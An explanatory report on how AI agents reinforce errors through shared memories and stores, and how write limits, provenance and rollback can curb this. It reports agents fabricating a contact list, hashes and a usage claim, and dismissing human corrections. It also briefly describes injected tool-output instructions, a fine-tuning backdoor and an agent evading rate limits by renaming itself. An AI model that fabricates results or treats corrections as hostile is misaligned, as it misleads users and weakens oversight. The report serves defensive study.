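# Limiting the feedback that AI agents impose on the knowledge they share

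## How agents come to read what other agents wrote

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that generates text) that other software runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans again until the task ends. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it has this cycle of planning, acting and observing.

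A language model does not learn from its work, because its parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same from one session to the next. People who build agents therefore give them places to write things down. Often several agents can write to and read from the same place, which this report calls a shared store. It can be a memory, a file system, a wiki, a knowledge base or a website. An entry is one item in the store, such as a fact, a file, a lesson or a page. When agents read entries and base new ones on them, they form a feedback loop. This lets agents learn from one another, but it can also lead them to treat their own earlier mistakes as evidence.

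### The 93-person contact list

One well-documented case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment run since April 2025 by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. Models from several companies each get a computer, internet access and a lasting memory, and they share a group chat as they work towards open-ended goals. In mid-May 2025 the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Four agents ended up working on it: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. They ran for two hours a day.

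According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 had the job of finding a venue, and made up a budget and a phone while doing it. It then made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look the list up. Sonnet created an empty file named "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93" (*Resonance* was the story's title) rather than reporting that there was no list.

In Reid and colleagues' account, once the file existed, every agent that came across it took it as proof that the list was real. All four spent four days trying to recover the contents. At one point o3 reported cryptographic hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that did not exist, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline with a machine-written summary that warns of possible inaccuracies. Opus tried to "rebuild" the list from its own mailbox and produced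 one that consisted of the agents and the help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venue contacts. Eventually o3 added some San Francisco media outlets. By then, the agents' attempts to recover a list that had never existed had produced lists with real addresses.

Several people repeatedly told the agents that the file had never existed, but the agents kept searching. The agents also believed that their signup form had lost responses. Five days before the event, an organiser had to tell them that it had not, and that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". AI Digest writes that the agents gave up searching for the list after four days and recognised that it had never existed, while Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in to end the search. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on it.

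The corrections did not last. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest's own review of the year, blames sycophantic agreement, the tendency of language models to go along with what others assert. Reid and colleagues put more weight on storage. They say the file system carried the claim from agent to agent without any message, and memory then anchored it. That is slightly too strong, since o3's instruction to Sonnet was a message. But once the file existed, agents could find the claim without another agent repeating it. A human correction was one line in a chat, while the list was in the shared files and in the notes that the agents reread when they started work.

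Even a correction can become a further entry. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an outside observer's account of the Village, describes agents that spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated, then interpreted the human denial that it existed as gaslighting. (This may be the same episode.) A later model's history of the Village presents the episode as the moment when the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

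The Village case shows that four capable models from three companies could keep a false entry in place for days even though nobody was attacking them, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Tekofsky calls the Village an existence proof and warns against generalising from it, because each model ran as a single copy with a single accumulated memory. She also reports that newer models do far better, and that GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of making up resources.

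### What happens at each turn of the loop

The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides memory into three operations, and its notation makes the loop easy to see. Mₜ is the contents of the store at step t, and φₜ is whatever the agent has just produced or received, such as a tool's output, a piece of reasoning or an evaluation of its own work.

- *Formation*, F(Mₜ, φₜ), selects what seems worth keeping and turns it into candidate entries.
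- *Evolution*, E, fits the candidates into the store. It may merge duplicates, resolve conflicts or discard items of little use, so that Mₜ₊₁ = E(F(Mₜ, φₜ)).
- *Retrieval*, R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q), returns the entries that seem relevant to what the agent currently observes, oₜ, and to its task, Q.

The agent chooses its next action based on the observation, the task and the retrieved entries. That action produces new material, φ, and the cycle starts again. If several agents use the same M, the φ from one becomes evidence for the others.

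These formulas do not distinguish an entry based on a new observation of the world from one based on an older entry, though a designer can add that distinction. Evolution can also remove what little information there was. When a Village agent's memory file grows too long, the agent replaces it with a summary. Kozobarich observes that after enough rounds of this only the conclusion survives. The file keeps "I verified before reporting" but loses the doubts and any account of how the agent verified it.

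However, a document creates feedback only if agents read it. The Village agents write onboarding guides that they never point newcomers to, and record lessons that they later have to relearn. During the *Resonance* weeks, AI Digest noticed that the agents hunted for a list that did not exist while Gemini forgot about the artwork it had made. Its staff could not explain why some information stayed in the agents' collective memory and some did not. Part of the reason is probably that software gives the model its memory file at every session, whereas an agent has to look for a guide in a folder.

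### Three routes and their speeds

What agents write feeds back to agents through an agent's own lasting memory, through retrieval from a shared store or the web, or through the training of new models.

Memory is the quickest way for agents' writing to get back into a model's input. A Village agent has to consolidate its memory after 40 actions. It decides what to add to its memory file, and the next session begins with that file in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it generates anything. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up agents in a live laboratory environment using OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. OpenClaw feeds an agent's instruction files to the model on every turn, and the agent can edit those files, so a change takes effect on the next turn. By default, OpenClaw also prompts the agent every 30 minutes to work through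 a checklist. In the laboratory, however, people mostly set the pace, because the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and kept asking for instructions.

An agent's entry reaches other agents when they retrieve it, so the delay lasts until another agent next looks. In a busy shared folder, that may be minutes. Many coding assistants look at the start of each session. On the open web, the delay depends on when a search returns the page, which an agent may also have written.

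Training takes far longer. After someone publishes a text, a developer has to collect it, train a model on it and release that model, which usually takes months. Hu and colleagues argue that agents need memory partly because nobody can rapidly update a model's parameters. Heise's *Mozilla cq*, a news article about a commons that agents query before unfamiliar work, notes that content from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, ended up in models' training data. Text that agents publish can enter training data the same way. It then influences every agent that runs on the new model, and nobody can remove it by deleting an entry. One possible result is model collapse, in which models lose diversity and accuracy when developers train them repeatedly on model output.

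### Why people build the loop anyway

An agent that can't read what other agents wrote has to start from nothing each time. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects and sells coding agents called Copilot, gives an example of the knowledge this wastes. A project states the version number of its API, the interface through which other programs use it, in the client code, the server code and the documentation. If the three places don't match, the connection may fail or cause bugs that are hard to trace. An experienced developer submits a change that updates all three. Copilot's reviewing agent notices the pattern and stores an entry with the rule, the three file locations and the reason for the rule.

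Some weeks later, a different Copilot agent changes the version number in one file. It finds the entry in its prompt and updates the other two files. If a new developer changes only one file, the reviewing agent points out the omission. The experienced developer never had to write the rule down or explain it to anyone.

In GitHub's test with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had these memories and 83% when it did not. For the reviewing agent, the share of positive feedback on its comments rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub was testing its own product, and a merge shows only that a developer accepted the code, not that the code was right. Still, a gain of seven percentage points in everyday use is large for a few lines of stored text. This useful side of the loop is called adaptation, in which agents record what they learn and do better because of it.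 Any control that slows or filters writing risks losing some of that benefit.

### Mistakes, habits and planted falsehoods

A wrong rule would have spread among the agents the same way the version-number rule did. In late 2025 the Village agents built a web tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and pitched it to non-profits. One of them, Heifer International, replied with a polite and probably automated rejection. According to Kozobarich, the agents turned the rejection into "social proof" that the tool was useful and noted in memory that all future outreach should mention it. By the end of the campaign, without any outsider planting false information, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

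Habits also spread between agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in an online shop because it kept misclicking. It recorded the failures in its memory as interface errors, so it treated later misclicks as system bugs too. Its complaints then led other agents to doubt their own computers. Tekofsky leaves open whether a fresh copy of Gemini without those notes would have developed the same pattern.

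Deliberate falsehoods spread through the same channels. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who inserts instructions into the output of a tool that many organisations' agents share. Some agents obey the instructions, while others include them in a summary for a colleague agent. Reid and colleagues also cite a training experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, in which poisoning a small fraction of a model's fine-tuning examples planted a hidden behaviour that leaked confidential information with over 80% success. But a defence designed only to detect attackers would have missed the contact list, the Heifer claim and Gemini's phantom bugs.

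### Who can impose a control

Getting rid of the empty file would have been easy in principle in the Village, because AI Digest runs the whole environment and could have deleted the file and edited the four agents' memories. If the agents had belonged to four companies, each company would have had to clean its own agent's memory, and nobody could have made it do so without a prior agreement. On a public website, strangers' agents might already have copied the list elsewhere.

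These situations correspond to the three settings of Reid and colleagues, who sort deployments by the minimum governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any rule it likes. Copilot's memories come close to this. GitHub restricts them to the project they came from, creates them only in response to actions by contributors with write permission and, in the preview that GitHub (2026) announced in January, deletes them after 28 days. AI Digest used the same kind of authority when it removed o3 from the Village after months of hallucinated information. However, an organisation can wrongly think it governs every agent in a system when a customer or supplier is using another agent on the other end of an exchange.

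Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, under agreed rules, but each still governs its own agents. A limit on writing or a common format for records must be in the agreement or the platform's terms, and the participants' interests may diverge.

*Open environments* have no common authority. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, comes close to this, because the operator of such a site can moderate the posts but does not govern the agents behind them. It had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. Agents also increasingly build the environments themselves. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute on servers that offer tools to agents, where the share showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. In an open environment,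 an organisation can decide what its own agents read and how far they rely on it, but anything more depends on other people voluntarily adopting shared standards.

The available controls act at different points in the loop. Write limits cap how many entries an agent may add or change in a period, or how much it may change at once. Provenance records identify who or what produced an entry, from which sources and on what evidence. Marks on machine-written text help readers and developers of later models recognise it on the open web. Separate stores keep new entries in an agent's own space, or in a branch (a working copy whose changes stay separate), until a person or process promotes them to a store that more agents read. Admission checks test a proposed entry before other agents can read it. Pauses stop agents from writing when a problem appears, and rollback returns all or part of the store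 to an earlier state.

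## How the loop spreads errors and narrows what is known

These controls do not all treat the same problem. A check that catches false entries does nothing for a store whose entries are all true but all alike. The feedback loop can distort shared knowledge in at least four ways:

- *Inherited error.* Agents copy a false entry into new ones, as they did with the AI Village's contact list.
- *Lost diversity.* Agents' answers become more and more alike, even if each answer is acceptable on its own.
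- *Drift of shared terms.* Agents start to use a word differently from one another, or from the people they work for.
- *Fewer fresh contributions.* People stop recording what they learn first hand, because an agent already gives them the answer they need.

### Inherited error

A simple equation helps to show how errors build up. The error-share model below is an illustration with made-up numbers, not a published result.

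Imagine a store that changes in rounds, and let p be the share of its entries that are false. In each round, a share d of the true entries goes out of date and becomes false. Reviewers correct a share c of the false entries. Agents also rewrite a share w of the store, which they pick at random. A rewritten entry may be false because the agent made a mistake of its own, which happens at rate e. It may also be false because the agent repeated an error that it read. If agents repeat such errors at rate h, this adds h·p. Then:

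next p = (1−w)(1−c)[p + d(1−p)] + w(e + h·p)

The first term covers the entries that agents leave alone, and the second covers the ones they rewrite. The store settles down when next p equals p. Collecting the terms in p on one side and dividing gives the steady state:

p = [(1−w)(1−c)d + w·e] / [(1−w)(1−(1−c)(1−d)) + w(1−h)]

This is a weighted average of two simpler levels. The first, e/(1−h), is the level the store would reach if agents rewrote all of it every round. The second, (1−c)d / (1−(1−c)(1−d)), is the level it would reach if only ageing and correction acted on it. Their weights are w(1−h) and (1−w)(1−(1−c)(1−d)), respectively. Slower writing shifts weight to the second level, so it helps only if that level is the lower of the two.

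Suppose that agents make mistakes of their own in 5% of what they write, repeat 80% of the errors they read and rewrite 20% of the store per round. Reviewers correct 5% of false entries per round, and nothing goes out of date. The two weights are then equal, so the store settles halfway between 25% and zero. That makes 12.5% of it false, which is two and a half times the agents' own error rate. Changing one number at a time gives:

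| Change to the example | False entries at the steady state |
|---|---|
| None (e = 0.05, h = 0.8, c = 0.05, d = 0, w = 0.2) | 12.5% |
| No correction (c = 0) | 25% |
| Twice as much correction (c = 0.1) | 8.3% |
| Half as many mistakes by agents (e = 0.025) | 6.3% |
| Agents repeat half the errors they read (h = 0.5) | 7.1% |
| Agents repeat no errors (h = 0) | 4.2% |
| 2% of true entries go out of date per round (d = 0.02) | 26.5% |

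If 2% of true entries go out of date in each round, the share of false entries more than doubles, even though the agents are as careful as before. Errors build up slowly, so someone who inspected the store early would think it was healthy. In the original example, a store that starts with no errors is 1% false after one round and about 7% after ten.

In the model, agents are equally likely to read any entry and reviewers are equally likely to catch any error. Neither assumption is realistic, and nobody seems to have measured e, h and c in a working store. But the closest findings suggest that agents repeat many errors and catch few. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticises the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier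 errors. Reid and colleagues also cite work by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. So a second model is a weaker reviewer than it looks, because it may well share the first one's mistake.

People miss errors too. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. Users overlooked it 39% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is less clear whether people have become better at checking their answers.

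Garetto and colleagues also built a more detailed model of a similar loop, in which copies of good and bad answers to a new question move between the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model. Each step may favour good answers or ignore quality. People then post some of the output from the search engine and the language model back onto the web. In the model, wrong answers can spread faster than anyone verifies them if people adopt AI quickly and rely on it more and more. Data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, are consistent with this, because good answers to new questions take considerable time and effort to appear there. A language model answers immediately, so its mistakes can start to spread long before anyone corrects them.

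### Lost diversity

Agents can narrow what a store contains without writing anything false. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested this for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches for documents and bases its answer on them. They studied what happens when some of the documents are self-authored, meaning the same model wrote them. Both work for Graphite Growth, a marketing firm with its own prompt-tracking tool, so they have a commercial interest in how AI systems choose what to recommend.

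They used 1,019 questions that have no single right answer, such as who the best streamers are on the video site Twitch, or how to improve one's personal branding. They started each question with the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for it in January 2026. In each round, a model answered the question ten times from its current references. The model then expanded one or more of the answers into online articles, under instructions not to change the answer, and those articles became references for later rounds. There were three designs:

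- In *Replace All*, self-authored articles took the place of every original reference after the first round. This ran for 10 rounds.
- In *Replace One*, a self-authored article took the place of one original reference per round, for 20 rounds.
- In *Search*, all the original references stayed in a pool, which gained one self-authored article per round. A search tool picked the ten most relevant passages from the pool, for 30 rounds.

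Druck and Smith counted a list question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. For other questions, they asked GPT-5.2 to compare ten sampled pairs of answers, and counted the question as collapsed if the two answers in every pair were paraphrases of each other.

Of 1,528 runs, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. The counts imply that about 8% had already collapsed in the first round, before any self-authored article came in, so the loop does not explain the whole figure. But the change is still very large. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases rose from 22% to 89%. The most realistic design, Search, collapsed in 74% to 83% of runs, depending on the experiment. In control runs without self-authored articles, the answers varied only as much as expected from random sampling, and they did not collapse.

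Which answers survived depended partly on chance. Nine runs of the Twitch question ended with nine different lists. When a model named the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten answers at the start but had disappeared by the tenth round.

A single self-authored article was often enough to start the process. In Replace One, 22.8% of list questions had collapsed by the second round, when only one of the five to ten references was self-authored. The figure was 28.7% in Replace All, where every reference was self-authored by then. The models also cited self-authored articles disproportionately often. In the second round of Replace One, a self-authored article had a 38.9% chance of being cited, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written pages.

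The self-authored articles answered the question more directly, which explains part of the gap. But the gap was still 38.2% to 13.3% among references that GPT-5.2 gave full marks for directness, organisation and relevance. After adjusting for eight quality scores, Druck and Smith found that self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while AI authorship in general added nothing. If agents treat the entries in a shared store the same way, a model's own errors will influence it more than their share of the store suggests, and the error-share model will be too optimistic.

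The simulations include no new content from other people, which is the most obvious thing that could prevent collapse. Druck and Smith left it out because including it would have required too many further assumptions. Two of the designs also assume that a search would find the self-authored articles. Druck and Smith did not test prompts that ask for variety or whether one model over-cites articles by another, and they do not claim to have proved that collapse is already happening on the web. The web is probably less vulnerable than these figures suggest, while a company's internal store, in which agents do nearly all the writing, is closer to the simulations.

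Using several models may not solve this. Druck and Smith cite a simulation by Wang and colleagues in which different models communicated through a shared database and became more alike over time.

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work for the search engine company Naver, show in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* how hard such narrowing can be to notice. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages, then added 20 AI-written pages one at a time. By the end, AI-written pages made up 67% of the pool and about 80% of the top ten results. Yet the accuracy of the final answers stayed at 68% with a common keyword-based ranking method, and rose only from 68% to 70% when a language model ranked the pages.

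The AI-written pages were right more often than the originals (67% of the time, against 52%) because the model had written each one by combining several originals. The pages did not draw on one another, so the experiment did not test repeated copying. Monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the shrinking range of sources. That loss also makes later errors harder to catch, since fewer entries disagree with a false one, and several pages that repeat one original can look like independent confirmation. An admission check that tests only whether an entry is true would not prevent these problems. Marking machine-written text, storing it separately and limiting how much of their own text agents retrieve would do more.

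### Model collapse and the case for keeping originals

Researchers first studied this kind of narrowing as model collapse, the effect of training models on text generated by other models. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues found that the text of successive language models became less diverse until it no longer resembled the original data.

Druck and Smith explain the mechanism with a die. If you roll a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then make a new die whose odds match those rolls, the new die can never roll a 2. Ten rolls miss at least one face about 73% of the time, so most dice would lose a face in the first generation, and no later generation could bring it back. A model trained on a finite sample of another model's text loses rare words and facts the same way, and it also makes errors in fitting the sample. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes early collapse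 as the loss of rare material, and late collapse as the narrowing of output until it no longer reflects the original data.

Larger samples only delay this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves it for a simple case in which each generation fits a bell-shaped distribution to samples from the one before. After T generations, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least 1 − exp(−T²d/(128πn)), where n is the smallest sample size in any generation and d is the effective number of dimensions in the data. A distance of 1 means the two distributions do not overlap. Because T is squared, doubling T raises this bound as much as cutting n to a quarter.

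All of this assumes that each generation trains only on the output of earlier models. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) instead kept the real data and added each generation's synthetic data to it, and collapse no longer occurred. This is closer to what happens on the web, where new pages mostly add to old ones instead of replacing them.

Research from 2025 and 2026 has mostly examined the limits of this reply. Even if nobody deletes the real data, its share of the total shrinks. *ForTIFAI* (2025) lowers the real share from 100% to 15% over six stages and counts the rounds before a model's performance drops below a threshold. *Context Collapse* cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Yet according to *The Deterministic Horizon*, even 1% real data is enough to change the outcome qualitatively.

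Those last two results address different questions, although they seem to contradict each other. Researchers define collapse in different ways, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) notes. Some mean that a model gets steadily worse until it is useless, while that paper means that a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural data. A little real data might stop the steady decline but still leave the model worse than if all its data had been natural. Researchers agree more on the basics. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey from August, treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping training stable.

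Correctness and diversity can also move in opposite directions. Garetto and colleagues cite an experiment by Briesch and colleagues in which correctness fell in the first generation and then rose over later ones while diversity declined. With purely synthetic data, diversity fell to zero.

A shared store can follow either pattern. If agents overwrite entries or replace notes with summaries, their text replaces the originals, and in that case collapse is inevitable. If they add entries beside the sources, the originals survive. But keeping the originals may not be enough when agents retrieve text instead of training on it. In the Search design of Druck and Smith, every original reference stayed in the pool, yet most runs collapsed because the model saw only ten passages at a time and the search tool picked self-authored ones more often than chance. So the originals need to stay in the store,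 and agents need to keep reading them.

### Drift of shared terms

Words can change their meaning in a store even if nobody makes a mistake. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, studied this with the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and propose a name for the same object. No name is better than another and the agents get no reward for agreeing, but groups of agents running on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, still settled on a single name.

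In the model that Tanaka uses to explain this, each agent has a set of probabilities, x, for the names it might use. A speaker picks one name, y, at random according to its own probabilities. The listener then shifts towards that name:

new x = (1−α)x + αy

Here α measures how far a single message moves the listener. If speakers could send their full set of probabilities, a group that began evenly divided would stay that way. But a speaker has to pick one word, the listener takes it as evidence, and the random choices add up until everyone agrees. Agreement takes longer in larger groups and when each message carries more information.

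The size of the group also affects which name wins. With 8 agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" for an object, the winner varied from run to run. With 800, a weak bias towards "Cat" consistently decided the outcome. Agreement among agents is therefore poor evidence that they reasoned their way to a good answer, since it may come from chance in a small group or from a slight shared bias in a large one.

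Agents need some naming convention, and an arbitrary name does no harm in itself. Problems arise if the word already has a meaning for people, or if different groups of agents settle on different words. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a test of an analytics platform in which several agents could call the same place "S1", "CNC-Bay-1" or "North Machining Area". The agents could also use different versions of the site's definitions, including its list of stations. An entry about a station could then be true under one version and false under another, and checking that entry alone would not reveal the problem.

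Summarising adds to the drift. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a stored preference whose strength changes as an agent repeatedly condenses its notes. Procedures can drift too. An agent that once found a convoluted workaround for a simple task may store it as the normal method and never look for a better one.

Reid and colleagues use a broader category, shared-understanding drift, which also includes invented facts and files such as the contact list. They distinguish it from cascading errors because it can happen without an initial mistake, even when every agent reasons correctly from the information it has. To limit drift in vocabulary, they recommend defining key terms in the task prompt and regularly checking terms against an outside source.

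*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a stricter remedy. Agents first apply their terms to the same events, then reason only with the terms on which they disagreed rarely enough. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% in fine-tuned language models. The method includes later retests because meanings can shift after a term passes. However, agents cannot use a term that fails until they renegotiate it, and new ideas are likely to need terms that nobody has tested yet.

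### Fewer fresh contributions

Everything so far concerns what agents do with the knowledge they have. The loop may also reduce the supply of new knowledge from people. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, set out a mathematical model of this. It is purely theoretical, and their working paper has not gone through peer review. It has four main assumptions:

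- A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, as well as knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Knowing the case is worth nothing without the general knowledge.
- People who work to understand their own case also produce a little general knowledge, which the community pools. Each person's contribution is too small to benefit that person, so people ignore it when they decide how much effort to make.
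- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
- Agentic AI gives people advice about their own case, and adds nothing to general knowledge.

Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge and L the total effort that people put into learning. In the next period, precision becomes X′:

1/X′ = 1/(X + λL) + Σ²

λ is the amount of general knowledge that each unit of effort yields, and Σ² measures how fast the world changes. Better advice from AI gives people less reason to study their own case, so L falls and general knowledge follows. But with less general knowledge, studying one's own case is less useful, so people make even less effort.

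How much general knowledge is lost depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. If a 1% fall in the reward for learning reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge falls as AI advice improves but settles above zero. If effort falls by more than 4%, general knowledge can disappear. A community that starts with little of it slides towards zero, while one that starts with plenty can stay at a high level. Once AI advice is accurate enough, general knowledge falls to zero in every community, however much it started with.

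The figure of 4 comes from the case where the stock, X, is already small. Keeping X from shrinking then takes effort proportional to X². People choose to make an effort proportional to X raised to half the elasticity, where the elasticity is the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in reward. If the elasticity is above 4, the effort people make falls faster than the effort required as X falls.

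In this model, people benefit from AI advice at first. Under some technical conditions, long-run welfare peaks at some level of accuracy and then declines, because each further improvement in the advice helps less while the loss of general knowledge hurts more.

Whether knowledge disappears completely depends heavily on the assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues show that if AI generates some general knowledge itself, the stock never falls to zero, although better personal advice still reduces it. They think AI is most plausibly able to do this where a computer can verify the result, as in games and formal proofs. If AI also helps people pool what they know, the harm persists only if pooling improves slowly enough as the advice gets better. An elasticity above 4 is also high, since a 10% cut in the reward would then reduce effort by at least a third. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate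 the real figure, and they note that professional standards such as minimum years of medical training keep effort up. The milder result, in which general knowledge shrinks but survives, is easier to believe.

Some evidence supports the first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that activity on Stack Overflow fell as programmers turned to generative AI, and that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas that ChatGPT covers well. These findings show that people contribute less, but not that the stock of knowledge has shrunk, because models may already be able to answer some of the questions people no longer post.

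Agents' stores depend on the same supply of human work. GitHub's version-number rule came from an experienced developer's work. When Copilot's agents passed it on, they did what Acemoglu and colleagues call aggregation, which always raises welfare in their main model. But if developers leave such work to agents, the agents will have fewer human examples to learn from and will have to discover the rules through their own testing.

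Filters on a store cannot replace contributions that nobody makes. Acemoglu and colleagues consider having a regulator add noise to the AI's advice, suppressing it completely until general knowledge has recovered and then permanently capping its accuracy. This would deliberately give people worse advice, which would be hard to defend to a patient who needs help today. Better sharing of what people learn has no such drawback in the model, but the accuracy of AI advice that a community can withstand rises only with the logarithm of the number of people who pool their knowledge.

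## Limits on how much and how fast agents may write

A write limit is the easiest of these controls to build because the software only has to count entries, without checking whether they are true. The limit therefore holds back good entries along with bad ones, so slowing writes does not always make the store more accurate.

### The token bucket

Programmers often limit speed with a token bucket. (These tokens are permissions to write. They have nothing to do with the units of text, also called tokens, that language models process.) It works like this:

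1. Each agent has a bucket that holds up to B tokens.
2. Each write uses up one token.
3. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses the write.
4. New tokens arrive at a steady rate, r, until the bucket is full.

Suppose B is 10 and r is 2 per hour. An agent with a full bucket can write ten entries at once. After that it has to wait half an hour for each new token. If it writes nothing for five hours, the bucket fills up and it can write another ten.

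Over a period T, an agent can use the B tokens it started with and the rT tokens that arrive, so it can write at most B + rT entries. With B = 10 and r = 2 per hour, the limit for a day is 10 + 2 × 24 = 58 entries. B sets the largest burst and r sets the long-run average, so a designer can let an agent write quickly for an hour without letting it keep up that rate for a month. A plain daily cap is cruder because an agent limited to 100 entries per day could write 100 just before midnight and another 100 just after.

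Such a limit is mainly useful for containing runaway loops, which can happen without an attacker. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering the same messages because nobody had told it when to stop. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token*, a talk by an Anthropic engineer (Malhotra, 2026), describes a more damaging case. A cleanup agent was about to delete computing jobs it had classed as unneeded. One step of its selection came out empty, so the filter matched every job, and the agent deleted about 200 in 90 seconds. Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped it after a few tens of deletions. An agent with the same bug could empty a wiki just as fast.

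Some existing write limits are too loose to curb this feedback because they are meant to protect servers. Mathub's *Rate Limiting*, a page of rules for bots on a collaboration site, allows each bot five wiki writes per minute. At that rate, one bot could rewrite a 1,000-page wiki in under three and a half hours.

### Why a cap per agent depends on identity

The daily limit of 58 entries applies to each bucket. If one agent can register 1,000 accounts, it gets 1,000 buckets and can write 58,000 entries per day.

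An agent may not even need new accounts to get around a limit. If agents state their own names when they make a request, Malhotra points out, one that has used up the allowance for "Sachin" can call itself "Sachin two". His team's solution is to send every request through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and everything else. The proxy holds the real credentials and labels each request with an identity that the agent can't change. Any jobs that the agent starts inherit the label, so they can draw on the same allowance.

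This works if one organisation runs all the agents. On an open site, somebody has to decide who counts as a separate writer, and Moltbook shows how difficult that is. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that the site's 1.5 million registered agents had only 17,000 human owners, and that anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. The technology news site Neowin reported that more than 400,000 accounts had been created because registration had no limit. If each agent had the bucket described above, 1.5 million agents could write 87 million entries per day. One bucket per owner would reduce this to 986,000.

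But other researchers found almost no sign of agents sharing an owner. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. Owners confirm that an agent is theirs by posting on X, and nearly all of the 106,916 linked X accounts had exactly one agent. *MoltGraph* (2026) found 2,328 agents under the account of Moltbook's founder, who used them for maintenance and testing, but no more than four under any other account. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms, but a Wiz researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

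They were partly counting different things. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that only about 185,000 agents, some 12% of those registered, had posted or commented by October 2026. So most of the mass-registered accounts probably never wrote anything. Still, "no bot farms" is too strong, because 98.8% of the linked X accounts had the default profile picture and the median account had no followers. Some people may have opened a new X account for each agent. If so, a cap per X account would limit them no more than a cap per agent.

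A cap per agent also does little to limit the total when many agents post. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, counted 371,221 posts on Moltbook on 9 February, 96% of them automated commands for claiming or launching cryptocurrency tokens. On the same day, 73,750 agents posted for the first time. Even if those newcomers had written every post, they would have averaged about five each, far below 58.

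### Limits on entries, reach and damage

Some limits work no matter how many names a writer has. A store can cap its total number of writes per day, although a runaway agent could then use up the whole allowance and lock everyone else out. It can also cap how often any one entry can change, which gives people time to notice a change to an important entry before other agents build on it. Wikipedia also has edit-rate rules, but they are for people and conventional bots.

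A store can also limit how many copies of the same text it accepts, whichever accounts post them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that 51.2% of the Moltbook comments it examined were exact duplicates of templates, and that one comment appeared 10,637 times. A limit on copies would have stopped most of these duplicates. However, a language model can easily reword a comment, so the limit would mostly catch agents that aren't trying to avoid it.

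Another option is to limit how far an entry travels. The messaging app WhatsApp, for example, lets people forward a message to at most five chats at a time, or only one if the message has already passed through a long chain of forwards. The limit is tied to the message, so opening a new account doesn't reset it, but pasting the text into a new message does. A limit of five still allows rapid growth. If everyone who received a message forwarded it to five more people, the tenth round would reach nearly ten million. With one forward each, the message would stop multiplying, which is why the stricter limit for heavily forwarded messages matters more than the general one.

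The equivalent in a shared store is a cap on how many agents may retrieve a new entry in its first day, or on how much of what an agent reads may be self-authored. The second cap addresses lost diversity better than a cap on writing does, because in Druck and Smith's simulations one new self-authored article per round was enough to make many answers collapse, and few write limits would be stricter than that.

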